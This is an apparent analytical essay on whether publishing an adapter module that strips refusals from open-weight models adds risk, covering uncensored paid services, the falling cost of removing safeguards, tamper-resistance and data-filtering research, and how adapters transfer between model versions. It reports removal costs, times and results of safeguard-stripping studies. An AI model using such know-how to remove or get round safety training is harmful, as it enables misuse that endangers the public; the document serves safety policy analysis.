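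A provider has to choose to do these things, and may have reasons not to. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that cloud companies run thousands of adapters on shared base models. The great majority of the customers who made them probably want nothing harmful, and many will have confidential data and won't want the provider to read their requests. Testing each adapter once at upload is less intrusive than reading everything customers type, but it won't show the provider how anyone uses the adapters that pass. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorist misuse of AI, favours legal obligations that extend along the supply chain to the companies that run models for customers.

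A user can run either the module or the full model on a private computer, with no host involved and no record left of the questions. Someone planning a serious crime therefore has good reason to avoid a shared server, however cheap it is. For a local user, the small file's only saving is a shorter download, because the hosting savings depend on sharing a server.

Renting a whole GPU server falls in between. The rental company knows who is paying but may not see what the customer asks the model. The customer can load a full checkpoint as easily as a module, and data centres have fast connections. At 1 Gbit/s, the module would save about 19 minutes on the first download and nothing after that, as long as the customer keeps the files.

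### Uncensored models as a paid service

By September 2026, people without suitable hardware could also pay to use a model that someone else had already stripped of many safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that month on a Palo Alto startup that sells a version of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. The startup advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the model still refuses to write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

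SC Media (2026), reporting on the launch, says that customers can use the service through a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company offers a moderation layer with rules that customers set themselves, and it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. In a later Gizmodo article, Wright (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the service agreed to write code to steal saved browser passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The service clearly accepts requests that an ordinary chatbot is supposed to refuse, whether or not its answers would work.

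In late October the company added a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, and advertised that it keeps neither customers' prompts nor the model's replies. Wright notes that the launch came in the same week as the disclosure of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, when a model that helps with hacking was unusually useful to attackers.

Such a service removes most of the advantage of hosting a module. The customer needs no GPU, base model or adapter, and doesn't have to find a provider that accepts uploads without checking them. For someone without hardware, the cost c of the cheapest route to a model without refusals falls to the price of the service. Uploading a module to a shared server could still be cheaper, but it takes more skill and the provider might notice.

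The service also weakens the argument that hosting brings oversight. A company that sells uncensored answers can watch its customers as any other provider can, but it has commercial reasons not to. Gizmodo found no US federal policy that requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. With a hosted service, a government would at least have an identifiable company to apply such a requirement to, which it doesn't have with a file that thousands of people have copied.

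Paid services may not offer the newest base model for days or weeks after its release, they may refuse a few subjects, and their customers can't verify a promise to keep no records. Someone who wants more privacy can run a full checkpoint locally. The first two limits could give a hosted module a small role, mainly on a provider that already runs the new base model for honest customers. Adding the module there takes 0.41 GB of memory, while a separate checkpoint would need two more GPUs. If the provider didn't test uploads, a customer with a working module could have it running within minutes.

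## What it costs to make such a module again

If anyone can remake a safety-stripping module for almost nothing, publishing one adds almost no risk. The cost of the cheapest route to a model without refusals, c, can never exceed the cost of remaking the module, and hardly anyone intent on misusing a model would give up over a few dollars. This argument is very strong for most open-weight models but weaker for the largest ones, and it would fail for a model whose safeguards were hard to remove.

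### The fall in cost and time

Volkov's paper continues work from 2023, in which researchers removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including rent for the machine. The resulting model refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests on two sets of test questions.

Volkov did the same to Llama 3 in 2024. On one rented data-centre GPU, this took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer methods cut these times to about one minute and 30 minutes. He reported that the same job had needed hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023, and he expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

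These prices cover only computing. They leave out failed attempts, the time it takes to learn the methods, and the work of collecting training examples, which Volkov's group had already done for earlier papers. A beginner in 2024 would have needed more than $2.50 and 45 minutes to repeat his result.

By 2026 a beginner could probably have removed a model's safeguards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story from May 2026 carried by the Irish Times, reports that the FT used a freely available tool to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The article gives no details of the machine, so the ten minutes can't be compared directly with Volkov's 45. The bigger change is in who can do the work. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the FT that removing safeguards once took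 a better-informed and more persistent person, and is now much easier for the average person.

Removing refusals from the strongest open-weight models still costs more. In April 2026 researchers from several institutions, including Brown University and the Anthropic Fellows Program, published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5*, an automated newsletter's summary of the evaluation, one tester cut the model's refusal rate from 100 to 5 per cent with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, while preserving its core capabilities. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, another second-hand account, gives the same cost and describes the model as the strongest open-weight model at the time. If the tester's time was worth $100 an hour, the labour cost about twice as much as the computing.

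| Year | Model | Computing cost | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | under $200 | not stated | one GPU |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | under $0.50 | 5 minutes | one data-centre GPU |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | under $2.50 | 45 minutes | one data-centre GPU |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | under $500 | about 10 hours of work | not stated |
| 2026 | Llama 3.3 | not stated | under 10 minutes | no specialist hardware |

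### What automation did to output

Easier tools have led people to publish more uncensored models. Before November 2025, making one required a working knowledge of how language models operate internally. Then a free tool automated most of the job. 10a Labs counted original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, leaving out compressed copies. People published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

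The number of accounts that had published at least one original model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Many of the newcomers published more than one model. About 49 per cent of the tool's users published only one, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning methods.

The tool can't account for the whole increase. It produced 54 per cent of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout the months after its release, about 155 of the 338 models a month came from other methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Interest in uncensored models was probably growing anyway, and there were more good base models to work on.

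The Irish Times reports that the tool's author gave the Financial Times a much higher figure, more than 3,500 models by May 2026. The 10a Labs percentages imply about 800 by early March. Some of the gap may come from two more months of growth and from models that 10a Labs' keyword search missed. He may also have counted copies that 10a Labs put in a separate category. Nobody seems to have checked his number independently.

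Either figure supports the case that the module adds little risk. A person who wants an uncensored version of a popular model can choose among many, and can make another if none is suitable. Both counts miss people who strip a model without releasing the result, so they understate how often people do this.

Automation also shrinks the group that the module would help most, because someone who can load an adapter can probably run an automated tool as well.

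### The delay after a new release

A module could still add risk if it arrived well before any alternative. A good uncensored version of the larger Llama 3 model took 20 days to appear in 2024. But in 2026 the developer of the automated tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

This figure is the tool author's own claim, and it measures how many minutes he took to finish a version himself, whereas Volkov counted the days until a high-quality version was public. Even if publication took ten times as long as the tool's author says, the delay would be 15 hours, so a module uploaded in the first hour would give its users a lead of less than a day.

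Few kinds of misuse depend on having the newest model that quickly. One that might is an attack on a newly disclosed software flaw, which has to happen before the victims install a fix. Even then, the attacker could start with an older uncensored model, so getting the new one sooner matters only if it can do something the older one can't.

The first version may also be poor. As Volkov points out, a stripped model can score highly for compliance while producing gibberish, because the usual test measures whether the model tries to answer. A carefully tested module could therefore stay useful after the first rough checkpoints appear, until somebody publishes one as good.

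### The largest models

Cost and skill are harder to dismiss as barriers for the largest open-weight models, where Tse and colleagues think the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

Kimi K3, the successor to the model in the April evaluation, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.4 TB of weights, according to a report on its release by Forkast, a trade news site. Holding the weights in memory takes at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB each, so nobody can attach a module to this model on a home computer.

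The same hardware cost limits how much a module can save. If each GPU rents for $4 an hour, 18 of them cost $72 an hour, so running Kimi K3 for seven hours would cost about $500, roughly what the tester's computing cost to strip Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 is larger, so stripping it would probably cost more, but a group that can afford to run it for weeks can probably afford that too. A lack of expertise is the more likely obstacle, since spreading a training run over many GPUs is harder than using one.

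If a hosting company already runs the model and accepts adapters without testing them, its customers need neither GPUs nor the skill to retrain anything. A working module could give them an uncensored version they couldn't otherwise get.

Ready-made alternatives are probably also scarcer for very large models. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the uncensored models and related files it identified were in the 3 to 8 billion parameter range, which suits ordinary computers. Uploading a complete stripped copy of a 1.4 TB model would take six and a half days at 20 Mbit/s, so its maker might well publish a module instead.

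These are also the models whose misuse could do the most damage. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11, and the best US models reached 28.5. An uncensored copy of an older model is therefore an imperfect substitute for a stripped version of the newest one.

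However, a module can only remove refusals that exist. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop working attacks on software flaws. The ordinary download is already enough for a hacker who wants that kind of help, so a safety-stripping module would add little even if remaking one were very expensive.

### Safeguards designed to survive retraining

Developers can also try to make such a module harder to remake by increasing the model's tamper resistance, which is how well its safeguards survive deliberate attempts at removal by someone who has the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. Most change the safety training itself, for example by training the model against simulated removal attempts.

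Researchers usually measure how well these defences resist further training by counting training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when outsiders test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

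In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, making 40 attempts to tune each attack to each model. Five of the models were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its harmful answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

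For each of the 21 models, including the five hardened versions, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also found that without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, they could produce models that scored as very harmful but might be too damaged to give anyone practical help.

That finding slightly supports the case for a shared module. Someone who remakes one badly may end up with a model that complies with requests but answers them poorly, and may need several attempts to do better. Using a module that someone else has tested avoids those attempts. This saves little when each attempt costs a few dollars, but it could save a considerable amount when each costs thousands.

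Stronger defences wouldn't necessarily be a serious barrier. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence could therefore be ten times as durable as today's best, and almost anyone could still afford to remake the module. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether getting suitable training data would hold attackers back.

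### Knowledge the model never learned

In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material, such as technical detail relevant to biological weapons, from the text used in the first stage of a model's training. The model can then provide much less information about the subject, even when it doesn't refuse.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a module that removes refusals can make that knowledge available again. If the relevant material was filtered out of the training data, the same module would make the model comply without giving it the knowledge to answer. To restore the capability, someone would have to train the model on that material, which takes a different kind of adapter and access to the right data.

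Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the aim is to shape a simple tendency such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear how well filtering works for hacking, because attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending one. A developer may therefore have to rely on refusals to prevent help with hacking, and a module can remove those refusals.

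OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective for these models. Another possible problem, according to Ethayarajh in The Irish Times, is that a model that has never seen harmful material might not notice when someone is using it maliciously.

Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that a user gives it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document that contained the answers. A module might help someone use a filtered model this way if the model would otherwise refuse to discuss the document. But that person first has to find the right document, which may take some of the expertise that the model lacks.

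### How durable filtering is

Filtering training data resists retraining better than removing knowledge after training, though the advantage depends on how the developer filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared several forms of filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget a subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, the one trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining to recover the knowledge as the unlearned model, and the one trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much. The gap between unlearning and filtering grew with model size.

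Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly suppressing a model's medical knowledge while it was still learning everything else. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At about a billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while the model with the added suppression needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. Even after much longer retraining, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

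2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. The multiple rose from three on the smallest model to 20 on the largest, so the method may protect a model with hundreds of billions of parameters much more strongly, though nobody has shown this yet.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the cost of reversing data filtering in biology models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities mostly intact. Retraining on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. This retraining cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

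Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for an ordinary language model with 6.9 billion parameters. In an earlier experiment, recovering what a strict filter had removed took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Refusal training withstands far less, but they estimate that this much training would cost less than $100. Scaling their estimate by model size and amount of text gives about five cents for the 2.09 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test, although the two experiments measured recovery in different ways.

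Maiwald and colleagues assume in their prices that the person already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. For a truly dangerous subject, the data may be the hardest part to get. Someone who could assemble good data would already know a lot about the subject and may need the model's help less.

Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. In their tests, the advantage of that same 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model could disappear or even reverse. Their results come from a limited number of short training runs, but they are a reason not to treat the published recovery figures as minimums.

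### When the cost of remaking matters

A shared module matters more when it is harder to remake. If remaking it costs $2.50 and takes less than an hour, a published module mostly saves people a little time and money. If remaking it takes $500 and ten hours of skilled work, a published module starts to help people who have the computing power but not the expertise. If removing a future defence took $50,000 and a specialist team, almost nobody who wanted to misuse the model could remove it alone, but one working module could let everyone with the base model do so.

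Tamper resistance that raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards to $50,000 might stop nearly all criminals from doing it themselves, but it protects the public only until one group pays that cost and publishes the result. Everyone else can then download the stripped version. Such a defence should therefore be judged mainly by whether the most capable person willing to publish a stripped version could afford to make one, rather than by what a typical criminal could afford.

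Publishing a full uncensored checkpoint would also save its users the $50,000 and the specialist work, and they wouldn't have to attach anything. A high cost of remaking therefore makes any working copy more dangerous, whether it is a module or a full checkpoint. The module has an advantage over a full checkpoint only where one is missing or impractical, as it may be for a 1.4 TB model on somebody else's servers. For smaller models, even that advantage is unlikely to last, because somebody can merge the module into a checkpoint without repeating the expensive work.

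## Whether one module works on later and stronger models

A full uncensored checkpoint is only as capable as the model it copies. The module is a separate file, so someone might hope to keep it and attach it to each stronger model as it appears. If this worked, they would have an uncensored version of every new release within minutes of downloading it, without having to make a new module or checkpoint. This would be the clearest way in which the module is riskier than a full uncensored model.

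Experiments with ordinary adapters suggest that a module made for one model rarely works well on later and stronger ones. An adapter usually loads on close relatives of its base model, but these tend to be little more capable than the base, and it usually fails to load on models that are much more capable.

### Why an adapter is tied to its base

An adapter's matrices have to fit the shape of W. Most matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 take in lists of 4,096 numbers, while most in the 70-billion-parameter version take in lists of 8,192. An A trained on the smaller model can't multiply the longer lists, so the adapter file won't load on the larger one.

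Even when the shapes match, the weights may not. If the developer trains the base further, W becomes W + D, where D is the change. The input x also becomes a different list x′, because it comes from earlier layers whose weights have changed too. The output is now

h = (W + D)x′ + BAx′

and B and A are still the numbers that suited W and x.

In the earlier example, B was the column (1, 2), A was the row (1, −1) and the input was (3, 1), so the correction was (2, 4). Suppose that after a model update, the same sentence reaches this matrix as (1, 3). Then Ax′ = 1 − 3 = −2, and the correction is (−2, −4), the reverse of what the maker intended. If the input were (2, 2), there would be no correction. Real updates are usually less drastic, but an adapter changes hundreds of matrices, and errors in one layer carry over into the next.

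A mismatch of this kind produces no error message, so it is easy to miss. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked a random sample of 80 public adapters. Only 7.5 per cent both matched their intended base and changed it more than trivially. Of those that loaded, 66 per cent had a mismatched base. Successful loading is therefore little evidence that a module will work.

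### A quantised copy of the same release

The module loads on a quantised copy of the model because the copy's matrices have the same shape and common serving programs compute the module's correction separately. The module's effect very probably survives quantisation too.

Let Q be the rounded version of W. As *LoftQ* (2023), a paper on training adapters for quantised models, points out, attaching an adapter to Q instead of W starts from slightly different weights. The size of the discrepancy is easy to work out:

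(Q + BA) − (W + BA) = Q − W

Attaching an adapter to a quantised model doesn't change the size of the error in the weights, and people who run quantised models already accept that error. This applies only when the adapter is attached, not when it is merged into the weights.

An experiment by Tran and Yu gives some indirect support. They trained adapters for competition mathematics directly on the 8-bit weights of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score rose from 50.5 per cent to between 60 and 61 per cent, about as much as with training on 16-bit weights. Low precision evidently doesn't prevent an adapter from being useful, but the experiment didn't test adapters trained on 16-bit weights and then moved to 8-bit weights.

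A module that works on quantised copies of a model saves its publisher some effort, because one file can work on several copies, while a publisher of full checkpoints has to upload each quantised copy separately. But these are all copies of the same model, so the module doesn't give the user a more capable one.

### A fine-tuned derivative

Many people train an open-weight model further on medical texts or computer code and publish the result as a complete model. The weight matrices keep their shapes, so a module made for the original model still loads. How much of the module's effect survives depends on how the extra training changed the weights.

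Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an adapter for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After each stage they attached the old adapter. It always did worse than on the original base model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, when the model had received the most extra training, so the amount of extra training doesn't by itself predict how much worse the adapter will do. Xu and colleagues suggest that news articles may resemble the model's original training text more closely.

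They give more exact figures for a version of the same model that they had trained on a general set of instructions. With the old adapter and the model's update added together at full strength, the model scored 52.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 81.4 per cent with an adapter trained from scratch on the new version and 24.5 per cent with no adapter. On a test that sorts documents into 20 topics, the corresponding scores were 35.6, 76.2 and 3.7 per cent. The old adapter was still useful, but in both tests it gave only around half of the improvement that retraining gave, or less.

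A portable module would also have the least competition on derivatives, since few people make uncensored versions of obscure medical or legal variants. However, a module would add less to many derivatives than to their base models, because even harmless further training can weaken refusals. Most derivatives are also only slightly more capable than their base, and only in one field, so someone who wants dangerous help would usually do as well with an uncensored checkpoint of the popular base model.

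### A new version with the same architecture

Developers sometimes train a model further and release it as a new version with the same layers and matrix shapes. An adapter made for the old version still loads on the new one, which may be noticeably better, so a module's most realistic chance of carrying over to a stronger model is in this case.

In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2 and InternLM2, and attached them unchanged to Qwen2.5 and InternLM2.5. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a refreshed version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained each adapter to predict which of 15 tags a particular user would give a film. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

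| Update and task | Adapter on the old version | Same adapter on the new version | Adapter retrained on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5: school maths | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5: competition maths | 44.1 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5: coding (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5: coding (MBPP) | 68.5 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5: common sense, average of eight tests | 84.1 | 69.1 | 85.1 |
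| InternLM2 to 2.5: school maths | 74.4 | 39.5 | 79.6 |
| InternLM2 to 2.5: competition maths | 28.9 | 25.3 | 39.1 |
| InternLM2 to 2.5: coding (HumanEval) | 47.6 | 59.8 | 63.4 |
| InternLM2 to 2.5: coding (MBPP) | 62.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 4B refresh: film tags | 58.9 | 51.6 | 58.3 |

Reusing an old adapter on a new version of the model scores between 0 and 45 percentage points lower than retraining the adapter for that version. In mathematics, the new version with the old adapter did worse than the old version, so a user would have done better not to upgrade. The coding results look much better, but they may partly reflect how well the new versions write code without any adapter.

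The damage is also hard to predict. In the tests that make up the common-sense average, the moved Qwen adapter scored 92.3 per cent on easy science questions, almost the same as a retrained adapter, but only 18.1 per cent on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

In the film test, copying the adapter made the results worse for 18 of the 19 users and turned 23 per cent of the previously correct answers into wrong ones. The copied adapter still beat a general film-tagging adapter trained for the new version, which scored 44.5 per cent. It kept about half of the improvement that retraining gave over that general adapter.

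Larger updates have sometimes transferred more successfully. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) transferred changes to all of a model's weights instead of small adapters. They took all the changes that Meta's later training, including instruction training, had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained for chat. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3 per cent, slightly above the 80.5 per cent of Meta's finished Llama 3.1. Skills carried over less well, with a score of 29.9 per cent on competition mathematics compared with 50.3 per cent for Meta's version.

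Another of their experiments is closer to the module's situation, because it moved a change from one finished chat model to the next. They trained the Llama 3.0 chat model on Turkish and applied the resulting change to the Llama 3.1 chat model. The newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same score the older model had reached after the training. The method also helped in Malagasy but not in Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the older one was after training.

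Lin and colleagues then tested how far apart two versions of a model can be for a change to transfer between them. They took five snapshots saved during OLMo 2's original training and trained each one further on school mathematics. The last snapshot scored 65.5 per cent before the mathematics training and 75.5 per cent after it. They also tried replacing its mathematics training with the change that training had made to an earlier snapshot. The change from the snapshot just before it raised the score from 65.5 to 77.1 per cent, but the change from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6 per cent.

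Aharon and colleagues report a failed transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the same pair of versions that worked well for Lin and colleagues. A public adapter for Llama 3 could be loaded on Llama 3.1, but it caused large changes that resembled noise. When they merged it into the model with three other adapters, the score on school mathematics fell by 21.7 points. With a properly matched adapter instead, the score fell by only 9.2 points. But the mismatched adapter's update was also nearly three times the size of the largest update among the matched adapters, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the damage came from the wrong base model and how much from the size.

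None of these experiments attached a safety-stripping module to a later version and measured the compliance rate, so any forecast about refusals is an inference. There is some reason to expect the effect to carry over between close versions, because refusing is a broad habit, more like following instructions than solving equations, and broad habits transferred best in the Llama experiments. The module also only has to stop the model from refusing, not improve its reasoning.

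The module may also work less well on a later version, because developers usually repeat the refusal training for each version and may change it, so the new refusals may work somewhat differently from the ones the module was built to remove. A badly matched module could also make the model's answers worse while removing its refusals. After a minor update, the most likely result is that some refusals remain and the answers are somewhat worse, but the user would have to test the module on the new version to find out.

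Even if the module transferred well, that wouldn't clearly distinguish it from a full uncensored checkpoint, which may be just as portable. Lin and colleagues worked from complete models, not adapter files, so an update doesn't have to exist as a small separate file before someone can reuse it.

### A larger or different model

An adapter for one model almost never loads on a larger model from the same family, because the larger model has bigger matrices and more layers. It often won't load on the next generation at the same size either. For example, an adapter for Qwen3 4B is unusable on Qwen3.5 4B. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, while Qwen3.5 4B has 32, and 24 of those use a different kind of attention with different matrices. The vocabulary, the list of words and word parts that the model can read and write, also grew from about 152,000 entries to 248,000.

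Part of an adapter can sometimes be reused on a newer model. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini have the same number of layers and the same width, but some of their attention matrices differ in shape. When Chen, Ni and colleagues copied the parts of a Phi-3.5-mini adapter that fitted Phi-4-mini, only 107 of the newer model's 2,555 answers changed, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points. A general adapter trained for Phi-4-mini raised its accuracy by about 17 points.

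Researchers have also proposed ways to convert adapters between models that don't match. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims to do this for ordinary adapters across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without further training. When Chen, Ni and colleagues built their own version of a different published method and tried it on the two Phi models, the converted film adapter scored 8.9 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the new model with no adapter. Their own system carries the film preferences across generations with little loss, but it trains a new adapter on the new model, which for a safety-stripping module would be closer to remaking it than reusing it.

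A module built for one model can't attach to most of the stronger models that would make it worth reusing, because large gains in ability tend to come with more parameters or a new design. For example, a module for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 can't attach to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

### Why a successful transfer would matter

If a module did work on a much stronger model, it could add considerable danger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how the gap between models with and without their safeguards changes with model size. It tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

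They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous knowledge × compliance rate

For biology, the accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of 283 openly harmful requests, and another language model judges whether each answer complied. The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the original model's score.

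Accuracy among the Llama models rose from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Because the original models complied so rarely, most of them scored below 0.05 whatever their size. One original 70-billion-parameter Llama scored higher because it already complied more often.

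If compliance reached 95 per cent for both the smallest and largest Llama, their stripped scores would be 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). The true difference in knowledge is probably wider than the difference in these scores, because each question has four possible answers and random guessing gets 25 per cent right. After correcting for guessing, accuracy was about 40 per cent for the smallest model and 80 per cent for the largest.

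The Qwen models showed the same trend, but two families aren't enough to establish a general rule. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy, because a model may answer harmless questions about a subject more accurately than dangerous ones. Some of the stripped models scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals on ordinary trivia questions. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, adds that the question sets are small and that other questions might give different results. A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

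The same formula gives the compliance a module would need on a new model to make the move worthwhile. Suppose a user has the smallest Llama with a well-matched module, which scores 0.52, and could somehow attach that module to the largest Llama. The score would rise only if compliance on the larger model exceeded 61 per cent (0.52 ÷ 0.85). A more realistic update might raise accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. If the module achieved 95 per cent compliance on its original base, it would need more than 89 per cent on the updated model to improve the score. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because a persistent user can repeat or reword a refused request. Still, a module that loses much of its effect could easily leave its user worse off than the old uncensored model would.

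### How long the advantage could last

A module that did carry over would give its user a head start and nothing more. Let p be the time from a new model's release until someone publishes a good uncensored version, and r the time the user would need to remake a module. The head start is then

at most the smaller of p and r

After that, the user could have had an equally uncensored model without the old module. The new version would probably also be better, because its maker trained it for the right weights.

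Earlier figures for p range from 20 days in 2024 to a claimed 90 minutes in 2026. Suppose a developer releases a compatible new version twice a year. A portable module would put its owner ahead of everyone else for 40 days a year if each delay were 20 days, two days a year if it were one day, and three hours a year if it were 90 minutes. The owner would also have to spend part of that time checking whether the old module still worked.

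For someone who can remake a module, r may be under an hour, which makes p irrelevant. Reuse appeals much more to companies that maintain many adapters. Xu and colleagues cite about four hours on a data-centre GPU to retrain a typical adapter, so a company with 2,000 of them would need about 8,000 GPU-hours after every update. Someone with a single module would need about four GPU-hours, or $16 at $4 an hour.

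The head start would be longest for very large or tamper-resistant models, but an old module is least likely to work on those. A new design changes the shapes, and new safeguards change the refusals the module has to suppress. The main exception is a minor update to a very large model. If a hosting company moved its customers to a new version with the same shapes, a customer with a module for the old version could try it at once, while a stripped copy of the whole model might take days to appear.

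## How uncensored models spread and survive removal

People already copy full uncensored models so widely that deleting one upload seldom makes a popular model unavailable. A detachable module would still add danger if it were even harder to remove from the internet, and its smaller file is easier to copy and hide. But most users seem to choose full models anyway.

### Originals and compressed copies

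The most detailed survey of the supply of uncensored models comes from 10a Labs, whose researchers searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. This produced 17,727 candidates. They then used GPT-5 to sort these into categories and reject about 30 per cent as irrelevant.

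The remaining 12,360 uploads included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 copies for each original. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful training datasets. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often it was wrong, so these figures are estimates.

The copies are unevenly spread. One publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two.

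The people who strip safeguards from models are mostly different from those who copy the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that publish original uncensored models and 1,011 that publish compressed copies, and only 24 per cent of the first group also belong to the second. Of the accounts that publish originals, 61 per cent had released just one.

Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and the largest made 36 per cent by itself. That account uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. The owner of another describes himself as part of the same team, so there may be only two separate operations.

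Compressing an uncensored model doesn't seem to bring its refusals back. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 compressed copies on 55 harmful prompts. The copies answered 68 per cent without refusing, compared with 72 per cent for the models they came from.

### Why convenience matters more than supply

10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A quarter of them were explicitly malicious. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each.

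The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before an automated stripping tool led people to upload many more models. 10a Labs links the growth to a second model registry, which belongs to a popular program for running models on a home computer and lets users install a model with a single command. The registry is mentioned in the instructions of 43 per cent of the projects, while only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the projects use one family of uncensored models that is available in the registry by default.

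10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easily they can deploy a model than to how many models exist. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it, because the base models were also improving in 2025. Project counts don't measure how many people use each project, either.

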